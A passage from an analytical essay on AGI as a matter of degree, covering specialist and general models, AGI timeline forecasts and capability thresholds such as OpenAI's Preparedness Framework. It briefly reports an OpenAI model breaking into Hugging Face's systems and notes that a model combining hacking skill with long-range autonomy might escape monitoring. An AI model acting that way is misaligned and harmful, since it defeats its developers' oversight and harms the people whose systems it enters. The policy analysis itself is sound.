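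After specialising, the small model outscored the original large one while using about an eighteenth as many parameters at each step. This supports the economic case for specialists, because a company that needs only one kind of work can get it from a much smaller model. But both specialists learned from worked solutions produced by a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3% on the same test, higher than either of them.

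Ficek and colleagues then prepared a version of the large model for the 2026 IOI. It could make 50 submissions per problem and use the feedback to revise its programs. It scored 535.4 out of 600, ahead of the best human's 498.27, though the run was unofficial and the organisers didn't supervise it.

General models have done even better with less help. Vals AI's *IOI* leaderboard (2026), updated in October, shows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with full marks on all 18 problems from 2024 to 2026. They could test their programs on inputs they wrote themselves, but got no feedback from submissions. The 2026 contest took place after Astra's training data ended, so Astra can't have memorised those answers. GPT-5.3 Codex, an older OpenAI model built for coding, scored 53.83%. These systems also differ in size, age and maker, so breadth may not fully explain the gap. But a specialist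 can't beat a perfect score, so in this field it can now compete only on cost.

### Mathematics contests

In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each worth seven points. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had to translate the problems into formal language first. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

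A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35 points. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. One of the Google researchers called it "very close to the main Gemini model", according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). An OpenAI model also scored 35, which the company credited to "general-purpose reinforcement learning" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

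Google's model had some specialised preparation, however. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that it was given extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, objected that neither company had published much about how its system worked. The models tested in *MathArena* (2025) scored below 40% on the same problems, compared with 83% for the two gold-level systems. Extra computing power may explain part of that gap, but the gold-level systems were not simply the models available to the public at the time.

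Two Chinese language models, from Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu, scored all 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad under official grading, a result only seven of the 666 human contestants matched, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). An investor also reported full marks for four other models, including Moonshot's general model Kimi K3, but AI agents graded those models' answers, as Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) points out.

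The mathematics results agree with the programming results, but they are weaker evidence for breadth because Google's 2025 winner was partly specialised. They do show that a general model with a little specialised training can replace a system designed for one subject. Unlike AlphaGeometry 2, the same model could also enter a programming contest.

### Finance and proteins

BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg built in 2023, is the best-known language model for finance. About half of its training text was financial, so it wasn't purely a finance model. Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with general models later that year, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43% on questions about company reports that required several steps of arithmetic, but BloombergGPT was better at picking out names in financial documents.

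GPT-4 was probably also a much larger model, so its lead may come more from size than from breadth. But size and breadth tend to go together, because a company can more easily justify the cost of a very large model if it sells to customers in every field. General models have not mastered finance either. All but one of those tested on GDPx's long finance assignments scored zero.

Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their standard example of a successful specialist. It predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier programs, but those programs were specialised too, so its success doesn't show that a broader system would have done worse. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to fall behind a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts. They base this on no free lunch and negative transfer, not on a test of such a system.

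Specialised models still lead in predicting protein structure, probably mainly because of their training data. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and structures that laboratories had measured, and it predicts the position of each atom. Biology textbooks contain very little that would help a language model do the same. But a language model can run AlphaFold as a tool, which gives the user both a broad assistant and a specialist's accuracy. In fields like this one, that combination seems more likely to last than either kind of system alone.

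### How far apart are two abilities?

These comparisons reflect an underlying dispute about how close one ability is to another. Yudkowsky explains it with two extreme positions that no one should hold.

An AI that learned to drive blue cars would be at least close to being able to drive red ones, because steering, braking and judging distances are the same in both. A developer would have to add something special to stop it from driving red cars.

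A tiny program that can do nothing else can play perfect tic-tac-toe by checking every possible move. This disproves the extreme view that even tic-tac-toe requires an intelligence deep enough to do anything a person can.

Most real disagreements are between these two positions. For example, people disagree about whether an AI that only makes predictions would be easy to turn into one that acts on its own, and about whether a superhuman engineer would have to understand human psychology.

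One way to measure the distance between two skills is by how much training a system needs to learn the second once it has the first. If a skill takes 1,000 hours of training from scratch but 10 hours after learning another skill, the two are close. The distance can be very different depending on which skill is learned first. A system that reasons well in general can learn tic-tac-toe from a paragraph of rules, while a perfect tic-tac-toe player has learned almost nothing that would help it reason about other subjects.

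By this standard, contest mathematics and contest programming look close, since OpenAI's 2025 model did very well at both, though it may simply have been trained heavily on both. Writing essays and predicting protein structures look much further apart. Other pairs appear to fall in between, since today's models' gains on tasks that a program can check have carried over only partly to work that needs judgment.

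If most useful abilities are close together, broad systems should usually win, because adding each new field would take little extra work. They have less advantage over a collection of specialists if most abilities are far apart. Abilities can be close together in some fields and far apart in others, as the contests and AlphaFold suggest.

### Can a system be kept narrow?

How far apart two abilities are also determines how easily a developer can build a system that has one but not the other. A copy of AlphaZero that plays chess can't give medical advice, and nobody had to take steps to prevent it from doing so, because chess and medicine are so far apart.

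Excluding an unwanted ability is much harder when it is closely related to a wanted one. Yudkowsky imagines a proposal to make AI safe by building a system that knows how to do good things but not bad ones, and compares it to the driver that can handle only blue cars. The developer would have to add a feature that blocks the unwanted ability, and if the feature failed, the ability would still be there. Similarly, a language model that refuses to answer dangerous questions about biology may still know the answers.

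OpenAI and NVIDIA both made their specialised contest systems by giving general language models more training in programming. This made the models better at contests but probably left them able to do much of what they could do before, so they had a wide range despite their narrow purpose. AlphaFold is narrow in both purpose and range, because it trained on proteins from the start. A rule that exempts narrow systems would need more than a product's name or intended use to distinguish these cases.

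The same problem arises with a group of systems, such as Drexler's services. A developer can limit each service to one task, a fixed budget and a short-term goal. But if one of the services can train new ones, the range of tasks the collection can do can keep growing even though each service stays narrow.

Programming is an especially hard skill to keep narrow. An AI that could write its own specialised algorithms, as in Yudkowsky's example, might gain new abilities easily even if different fields had little in common. Unlike chess skill, which doesn't help a system with chemistry, programming skill could let it train a chemistry model if it had the data and computing power. Keeping such a system narrow would therefore mean controlling its access to both.

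## How does a matter-of-degree view change forecasts?

If generality has many levels, the date forecast for AGI depends on which level the forecaster has in mind. Recent forecasts of milestones called AGI or human-level AI range from 2027 to 2098. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but two wordings within a single survey have produced dates 56 years apart. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by giving dates for several levels, or by predicting how much AI will be able to do in a given year. A single date may still be useful if one ability, most likely the ability to do AI research, quickly leads to the others.

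### Ten task families

Suppose there are ten families of tasks, and AI reaches human level in them in 2026, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2055. These dates are invented, but one would expect an early cluster followed by a long tail from systems as uneven as today's.

| What counts as AGI | Date |
|---|---|
| Human level in half the families | 2028 |
| Human level in nine tenths of them | 2040 |
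| Human level in all of them | 2055 |

Three forecasters who agree about every family could therefore disagree by 27 years about when AGI will arrive. The date also depends on how much weight each family gets. If the last family makes up half of what people do, and the other nine share the rest equally, AI doesn't cover half the total until 2040.

The date for the strictest definition also depends entirely on the hardest family. If that family takes until 2045 instead of 2055, the date for all ten becomes ten years earlier, while the other two dates stay the same.

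Uncertainty makes the forecast date for meeting a strict definition even later. Suppose each family has a 90% chance of reaching human level by 2040, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, while the chance that at least five do is over 99.9%. The effect would be smaller in practice because real abilities aren't independent, since one advance can help with several of them.

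### Every task and every occupation

The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times. It asks when AI will reach two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

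| Year of survey | Machine intelligence | Full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The machine-intelligence dates and the latest automation date are from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The earlier automation dates are from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a prediction-market question.

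AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect developments since then. According to Portfolio, about 10% of invited researchers replied, and 1,580 answers remained after screening. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

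The gap is strange because the forecasts put full automation later than machine intelligence. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation as well. Full automation should therefore come no later than machine intelligence. The researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

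*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but the survey question is about when machines could be built, not when employers would use them, though respondents may have been thinking about adoption anyway. The wording may also matter, if "every task" makes people think of typical tasks while "any occupation" makes them look for the hardest one. They would then be answering something like the nine-tenths question in the first case and the all-ten question in the second.

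The 2023 survey fits this second explanation fairly well. The dates for a 10% chance of each milestone were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037, but the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart.

Even the date for one milestone depends partly on how analysts process the survey answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require several judgement calls. For example, if three people give 2030, 2040 and 2150, the middle answer is 2040 but the average is 2073.

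### Stricter and looser tests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two well-known questions about AGI. The weaker one requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger one requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, high scores on exam questions from many fields and on programming problems, and the ability to assemble a model car with robotic hands. In late July 2026, the forecasters' central estimates were August 2028 for the weaker question and October 2032 for the stronger one. Either question could stay open for years because of one item, such as the model car, even if AI had passed all the others.

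The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much more demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

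That assumption is easy to miss when someone quotes only the date. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, then the chance by 2050 is about 40%. This figure is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The institute's date is 18 years later than the one for Metaculus's stronger question, even though only Metaculus requires a robot. The difference in definitions can't fully explain the gap, since the two groups of forecasters are different and may disagree about the speed of progress. In a fair test, the same people would give forecasts under both definitions.

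Giving forecasters the same definition doesn't remove much of their disagreement either. In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% said nobody will ever build it. The poll is too small to show what the whole field believes, but people who disagree about whether such a system already exists are probably interpreting "a wide range" differently.

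### A ladder of milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives separate dates for several milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Write code so well that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Take over AI research |
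| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Do virtually all cognitive tasks much better than the best humans |

The group uses "AGI" to mean the third of these, a far higher standard than the median skilled adult that Morris and colleagues use for "Competent AGI".

The dates have moved back and forth. The group's April 2025 scenario, which Astral Codex Ten presented in *Introducing AI 2027*, had AI reach human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence in early 2028. The scenario followed the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median, the year by which he saw a 50% chance, was already 2028. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail, so one person using one definition can honestly give two dates.

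In December 2025 the group published a new model with much later dates. 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reports them as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated. By April 2026 the dates had moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

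Then in November 2026 METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

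Kokotajlo's group responded by forecasting that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland's earlier median had been about 2030. The group's members also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a little under 50%.

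A lot therefore depends on one report that outsiders can't fully check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, as Infobae notes, removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its measure may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The ladder at least shows what has changed. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the group revised its view of how much AI speeds up AI research, and the dates moved with it. Someone who saw only "AGI" move from the early 2030s to the late 2020s couldn't tell whether the forecasters had changed their view of AI or their definition of "AGI".

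Even a well-defined milestone can have several dates. Mowshowitz lists the time until a system exists, until it affects the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, and until people can no longer change the outcome. These dates could be years apart, and someone planning for job losses needs a different date from someone planning for loss of control.

### Forecasts without a single date

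The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed "t-AGI", where t is a length of time. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, explains that a "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a person one second, such as recognising an object in a picture, and a "1-month AGI" can do most tasks that take a month, such as developing a new app. A forecaster can then give separate dates for 1-hour, 1-day and 1-month AGI.

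The length of task that AI can do must double between seven and eight times to go from an hour to a working month of about 170 hours. If it doubles every four months, that takes about two and a half years. If it doubles every 20 months, roughly the rate that METR found for driving in 2025, that takes more than twelve years.

When a system's abilities are uneven, its place on Ngo's scale still depends on how "most" is defined. Suppose a system can do 40-hour tasks in programming, 10-hour tasks in mathematics, 2-hour tasks in law, 1-hour tasks in office software and 2-minute tasks in a kitchen. It is a 2-hour AGI if three of the five fields are enough, and a 2-minute AGI if it needs all five. Forecasting each field separately would avoid this problem and be more useful to a law firm than any figure for AI as a whole.

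Researchers already have lists of tasks that could support such forecasts. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) started from 18,786 tasks in a database of occupations and kept those with an estimated automation potential of at least 10%. Further selection left 11,536 tasks, and people with experience of the job judged examples of them. Repeating the exercise every year could show how fast AI is improving in each occupation. But the first step removed more than a third of the tasks, so forecasters would learn little about work that AI can hardly help with.

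Another approach is to fix the year and ask how much AI will be able to do by then. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people what share of their own current work AI will be able to do by 2030. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. Both answers could be right, since the two groups do different jobs. But when asked whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which doesn't depend on the respondent's job, 91% of the staff said yes, compared with 39% of American adults. More precise questions can separate real disagreement from confusion about words, but they don't remove the disagreement.

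Some surveys use scenarios as a compromise. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study in which 69 economists gave a 47% chance to "moderate" progress by 2030 and 14% to "rapid" progress. Moderate progress includes semi-autonomous research labs, high-quality novels and complex projects completed with oversight. AI might well write the novels without being able to run the labs, and it's not obvious what a forecaster should say then. A scenario that bundles abilities together therefore has some of the same problems as the term "AGI".

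*Four Phases of AGI* divides progress into four blurry bands: below human level, human level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent. It suggests one possible timeline, with human-level systems from 2025 to 2028, moderately superhuman ones from 2028 to 2035 and superintelligence after that. The bands can vary in length, so a forecaster who expects AI to quickly go far beyond human level can make the third band very short, while one who expects progress to stop near human level can leave it out.

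The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* that no level of capability will have sudden effects on the economy, because businesses need years or decades to develop products around a technology and change how people work. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose power was obvious as soon as it exploded. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they say, businesses and governments wouldn't know what to do differently the next day. Henry Papadatos, the head of the French nonprofit SaferAI, says in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* that the term "AGI" made sense when AI systems only played games like chess and Go, but means less now that systems are fairly general.

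Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect larger effects than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they too question whether one decisive change will come when human-level AGI appears. They suggest that AI may instead bring a series of transformative changes as breakthroughs arrive in different areas of science and technology.

Falling costs are one reason to expect a series of milestones. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold every year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. If AI reaches human level at a job in 2026 but costs $1 million where a person charges $1,000, it wouldn't become cheaper than the person until about 2031. Both of AI Impacts' milestones require AI to be cheaper as well as better, so they should come later than milestones that ignore cost. The trend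 may not last, though, and Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AI might need much more computing power.

### The case for a single date

Giving each ability its own date is much less useful if one of them determines all the later dates. Suppose AI research is the sixth family in the invented example, so AI reaches human level at it in 2029. If progress then speeds up, the long tail of later dates gets shorter.

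| Family | No speed-up | Twice as fast after 2029 | Five times as fast after 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 2031 | 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Eighth | 2034 | Mid-2031 | 2030 |
| Ninth | 2040 | Mid-2034 | Early 2031 |
| Tenth | 2055 | 2042 | Early 2034 |

With a fivefold speed-up, 26 years of progress would take about five years. The example's three definitions of AGI would then give dates only six years apart, and 2029 would be a better date to plan around than any of those dates. This assumes that faster AI research speeds up progress equally in every family. The tenth family may speed up much less if it is physical work that depends on building and testing robots.

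Many prominent researchers take this possibility seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Smooth measures can also hide sudden effects. Suppose a research project takes 100 days of human work, and AI can do a share of that work almost instantly. If AI does half the work, the project takes 50 days. At 90% it takes ten days, and at 99% it takes one. Automating the first 50% doubles the speed of research, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Someone charting the share that AI can do might see a steady rise throughout, with little warning of the jump in speed at the end.

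This effect has a limit, because automation doesn't remove time spent waiting. If running experiments on computers takes 20 of the 100 days, the project will take at least 20 days, however good the AI is.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam argues that AI's effect on AI research is still far too weak to cause runaway progress. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simple model, if the feedback needs to be five times stronger, a 10% improvement leads to a further 2%, then 0.4% and so on, and the total levels off at 12.5%. Naam also argued in September 2026 that nobody had yet seen AI progress accelerate. METR's report two months later is evidence against that claim, but not against his argument that each advance needs more research and computing power than the last.

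Forecasters have also been cautious about such an acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. So they thought this milestone would make the acceleration more likely, but they still didn't expect it to happen.

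Noah Smith, an economics blogger, doubts that it matters so much whether an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he says AI will look godlike by 2040 either way. But people who have to prepare for it would still care a great deal whether they had one year or thirteen.

Forecasting a single date seems well justified for automated AI research and much less so for AGI. A system might be able to do AI research but not most other things. AISafety.info lists two older terms for roughly this idea: "seed AI", which can program well enough to start improving itself, and "PASTA", which can automate science and technology. Neither has to be an AGI. A forecaster waiting for AI to match people at most tasks could therefore miss the automation of AI research, which might matter most.

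Such a date should also come with its probability. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it assumes there is more time than this or fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. A 40% chance in one year calls for preparing for both outcomes, which readers can't tell from the most likely date alone.

### Breadth beyond the human range

All of these forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's forecast of superintelligence, compare AI with people at things that people do, so none of them covers breadth beyond the human range. *Four Phases of AGI* lists measuring general intelligence beyond that range as an unsolved problem.

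A forecasting question could list 20 tasks that no team of people can do but whose answers can be checked, and ask how many of them a single AI system will be able to learn by the end of 2032. The organisers could settle the question in these steps.

1. A panel lists 200 kinds of data that people can't interpret directly, each with an outcome to predict. Examples might be how a change in DNA affects a cell, what a whale does after a particular call, or when a machine will fail given the way it vibrates.
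2. Developers submit their systems, and only then does the panel choose 20 items from the list at random. This makes it harder to train a system for the test.
3. For each item, the system gets a set of examples and a fixed amount of computing power, with no help from engineers. A team of experts gets the same examples, a year to work on them and any software from before 2020.
4. The item counts if the system passes a mark that the panel set in advance, on new cases, and the team doesn't.
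5. The same system also takes a broad test of ordinary human tasks, to show whether it has added to human breadth or only replaced some of it.

Forecasters could then predict the number of items at several dates, perhaps two by 2028 and eight by 2032, without drawing a line between general and narrow systems.

The question would still depend on human choices. The panel can list only data that people have thought of collecting, and the 2020 limit on software, which keeps the team from using the AI itself, is arbitrary. The human side would also be expensive, since twenty experts spending a year on each of 20 items comes to 400 person-years of work. Five experts spending a month on each would need only about eight person-years, but beating them would show only that the system was broader than a small team with little time.

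## Where should capability thresholds be drawn?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. AI companies mostly set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Other proposals judge a system by broad properties like autonomy and generality, or ban everything past a single line at AGI or superintelligence. Few of these rules would be triggered by a system's breadth if it was only average at each job. It would probably be better to combine a crude limit on the most powerful systems with graded rules below it that include breadth as an explicit criterion.

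### One danger at a time

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three domains.

| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole production of a biological threat without human help |
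| Cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

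If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls while developing it and safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar lists. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included thresholds for the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its September 2025 framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and also discussed models that might undermine human control.

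### How Astra reached Critical

OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, shows how such a threshold works in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the still unreleased model. It based this on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

OpenAI then made many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity wait until they met a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. Astra was one reason, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites an incident in which a different OpenAI model had broken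 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company released it later that month with stronger safeguards.

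The threshold led a company to delay valuable work, which is more than many critics of voluntary rules would expect. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results itself. The threshold's definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework while its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. iXBT's *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in late July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing these risks and divided its work among other teams.

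Astra's breadth played no part in OpenAI's decision to call it Critical. OpenAI would have had the same reason if Astra could only break into computers.

### What a list of dangers can miss

A list of dangers can include only those that someone has thought of. OpenAI tracks a domain only if it can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the ability involved. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be new, meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

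These are sensible criteria for spending a limited testing budget, but they leave out abilities that nobody knows how to test, and a system broader than people is especially likely to have some. For example, no one would have written a threshold for reading raw DNA before someone thought of training a machine to do it.

Even among known dangers, it isn't obvious which should have thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion, and a model would have reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, saying it didn't fit the criteria. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this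 unconvincing, since the need for other measures doesn't make a threshold unnecessary.

OpenAI now has a second list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of what it calls systemic risks. According to iXBT, these are cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is not on OpenAI's first list.

Combinations of abilities are a bigger problem. Suppose a large fraud needs a lawyer, an accountant, a programmer, a forger and a smooth talker. Nobody is good at all five jobs, so the organiser has to recruit accomplices. If each of five accomplices independently has a 20% chance of going to the police, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A system that can do all five jobs removes this protection. Testing each skill separately could miss the danger, because the system might score no better than ordinary on any of them.

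OpenAI does allow for one combination of capabilities, which is skill at hacking and the ability to pursue a long plan without direction. A model with both might escape the company's monitoring, and OpenAI notes that it could then be unable to track any other risk. But long-range autonomy is only a "research category", which means OpenAI is studying it and hasn't set a threshold. A model's long-range autonomy leads to an extra report on safeguards only if the model has already reached High or Critical in a tracked domain.

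Nobody could test every combination of domains, since a hundred domains have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. This is the main reason to consider rules that apply to the system as a whole.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes a rule based on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Intelligence" here means competence at cognitive tasks, which is roughly what most researchers call capability. Many existing systems are high on one or two of these properties. Aguirre considers a system most dangerous when it is high on all three, because it could then replace people entirely and would be very hard to control.

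He would make developers of such systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Everyone responsible for the system would share this liability, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid the strict rules by showing that their system lacked one of the three properties or was safe enough for other reasons.

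| What the system lacks | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An AGI at or above the level of top human experts | Strict liability, and a judge could order work to stop |
| High intelligence | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Ordinary liability for fault |
| Generality | A self-driving car | The regulation it already faces, with no extra liability |
| Autonomy | A very capable system that only answers questions | Ordinary liability for fault |
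| Two of the three | AlphaGo, or a small language model | Still easier to exempt |

Licensing would follow as governments set up regulators. A developer would only have to notify the regulator at the lowest tier, but at the highest it would need quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before starting development. Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers already provide for aircraft.

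He also grades general-purpose systems by performance. The scale in *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, starts with systems at the average human level, followed by systems that do most tasks at expert level with limited autonomy. "Full" AGI does roughly everything people can do intellectually at expert level or better, and superintelligence outperforms humanity's combined expertise. Unlike most definitions of superintelligence, his allows it to outperform people in generality as well as in quality or speed.

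The scheme's advantage is that it counts generality in its own right. Its weakness is that it requires high scores on all three properties, so one lower score is enough to exempt a system from the strictest rules. Suppose there were agreed scales from 0 to 10, and "high" meant 8. A system with 8 for autonomy, 10 for generality and 5 for intelligence would be exempt, however general it was. A regulator could multiply the scores instead. That system would get 400, a system with 8 on everything would get 512, and a self-driving car with 9, 1 and 8 would get 72. A limit of 350 would cover the broad system but not the car. But there are no agreed scales, so for now nobody could apply either version exactly.

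*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, takes a similar approach with four properties. It builds a profile of an agent by rating its autonomy, its power to affect its surroundings, the complexity of the goals it can pursue and its generality, and doesn't single out one combination as the danger. A regulator could, for example, require human approval for agents with high autonomy and a strong effect on the physical world, and separate audits for very general agents. This is more flexible than Aguirre's overlap, but someone still has to choose which profiles need which safeguards, and there would be 1,296 profiles if all four properties had six levels, as generality does.

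Measurement is a problem for both schemes. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed ways to measure how far a system behaves like an agent, using five properties that include autonomy and the ability to learn. It found no standard set of tests. One leaderboard combines nine benchmarks, but these measure particular abilities, such as solving programming problems, rather than the underlying properties.

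Aguirre concedes that pushing one of these properties very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A small software change could therefore turn a system exempted as "passive" into an autonomous one.

### A single line

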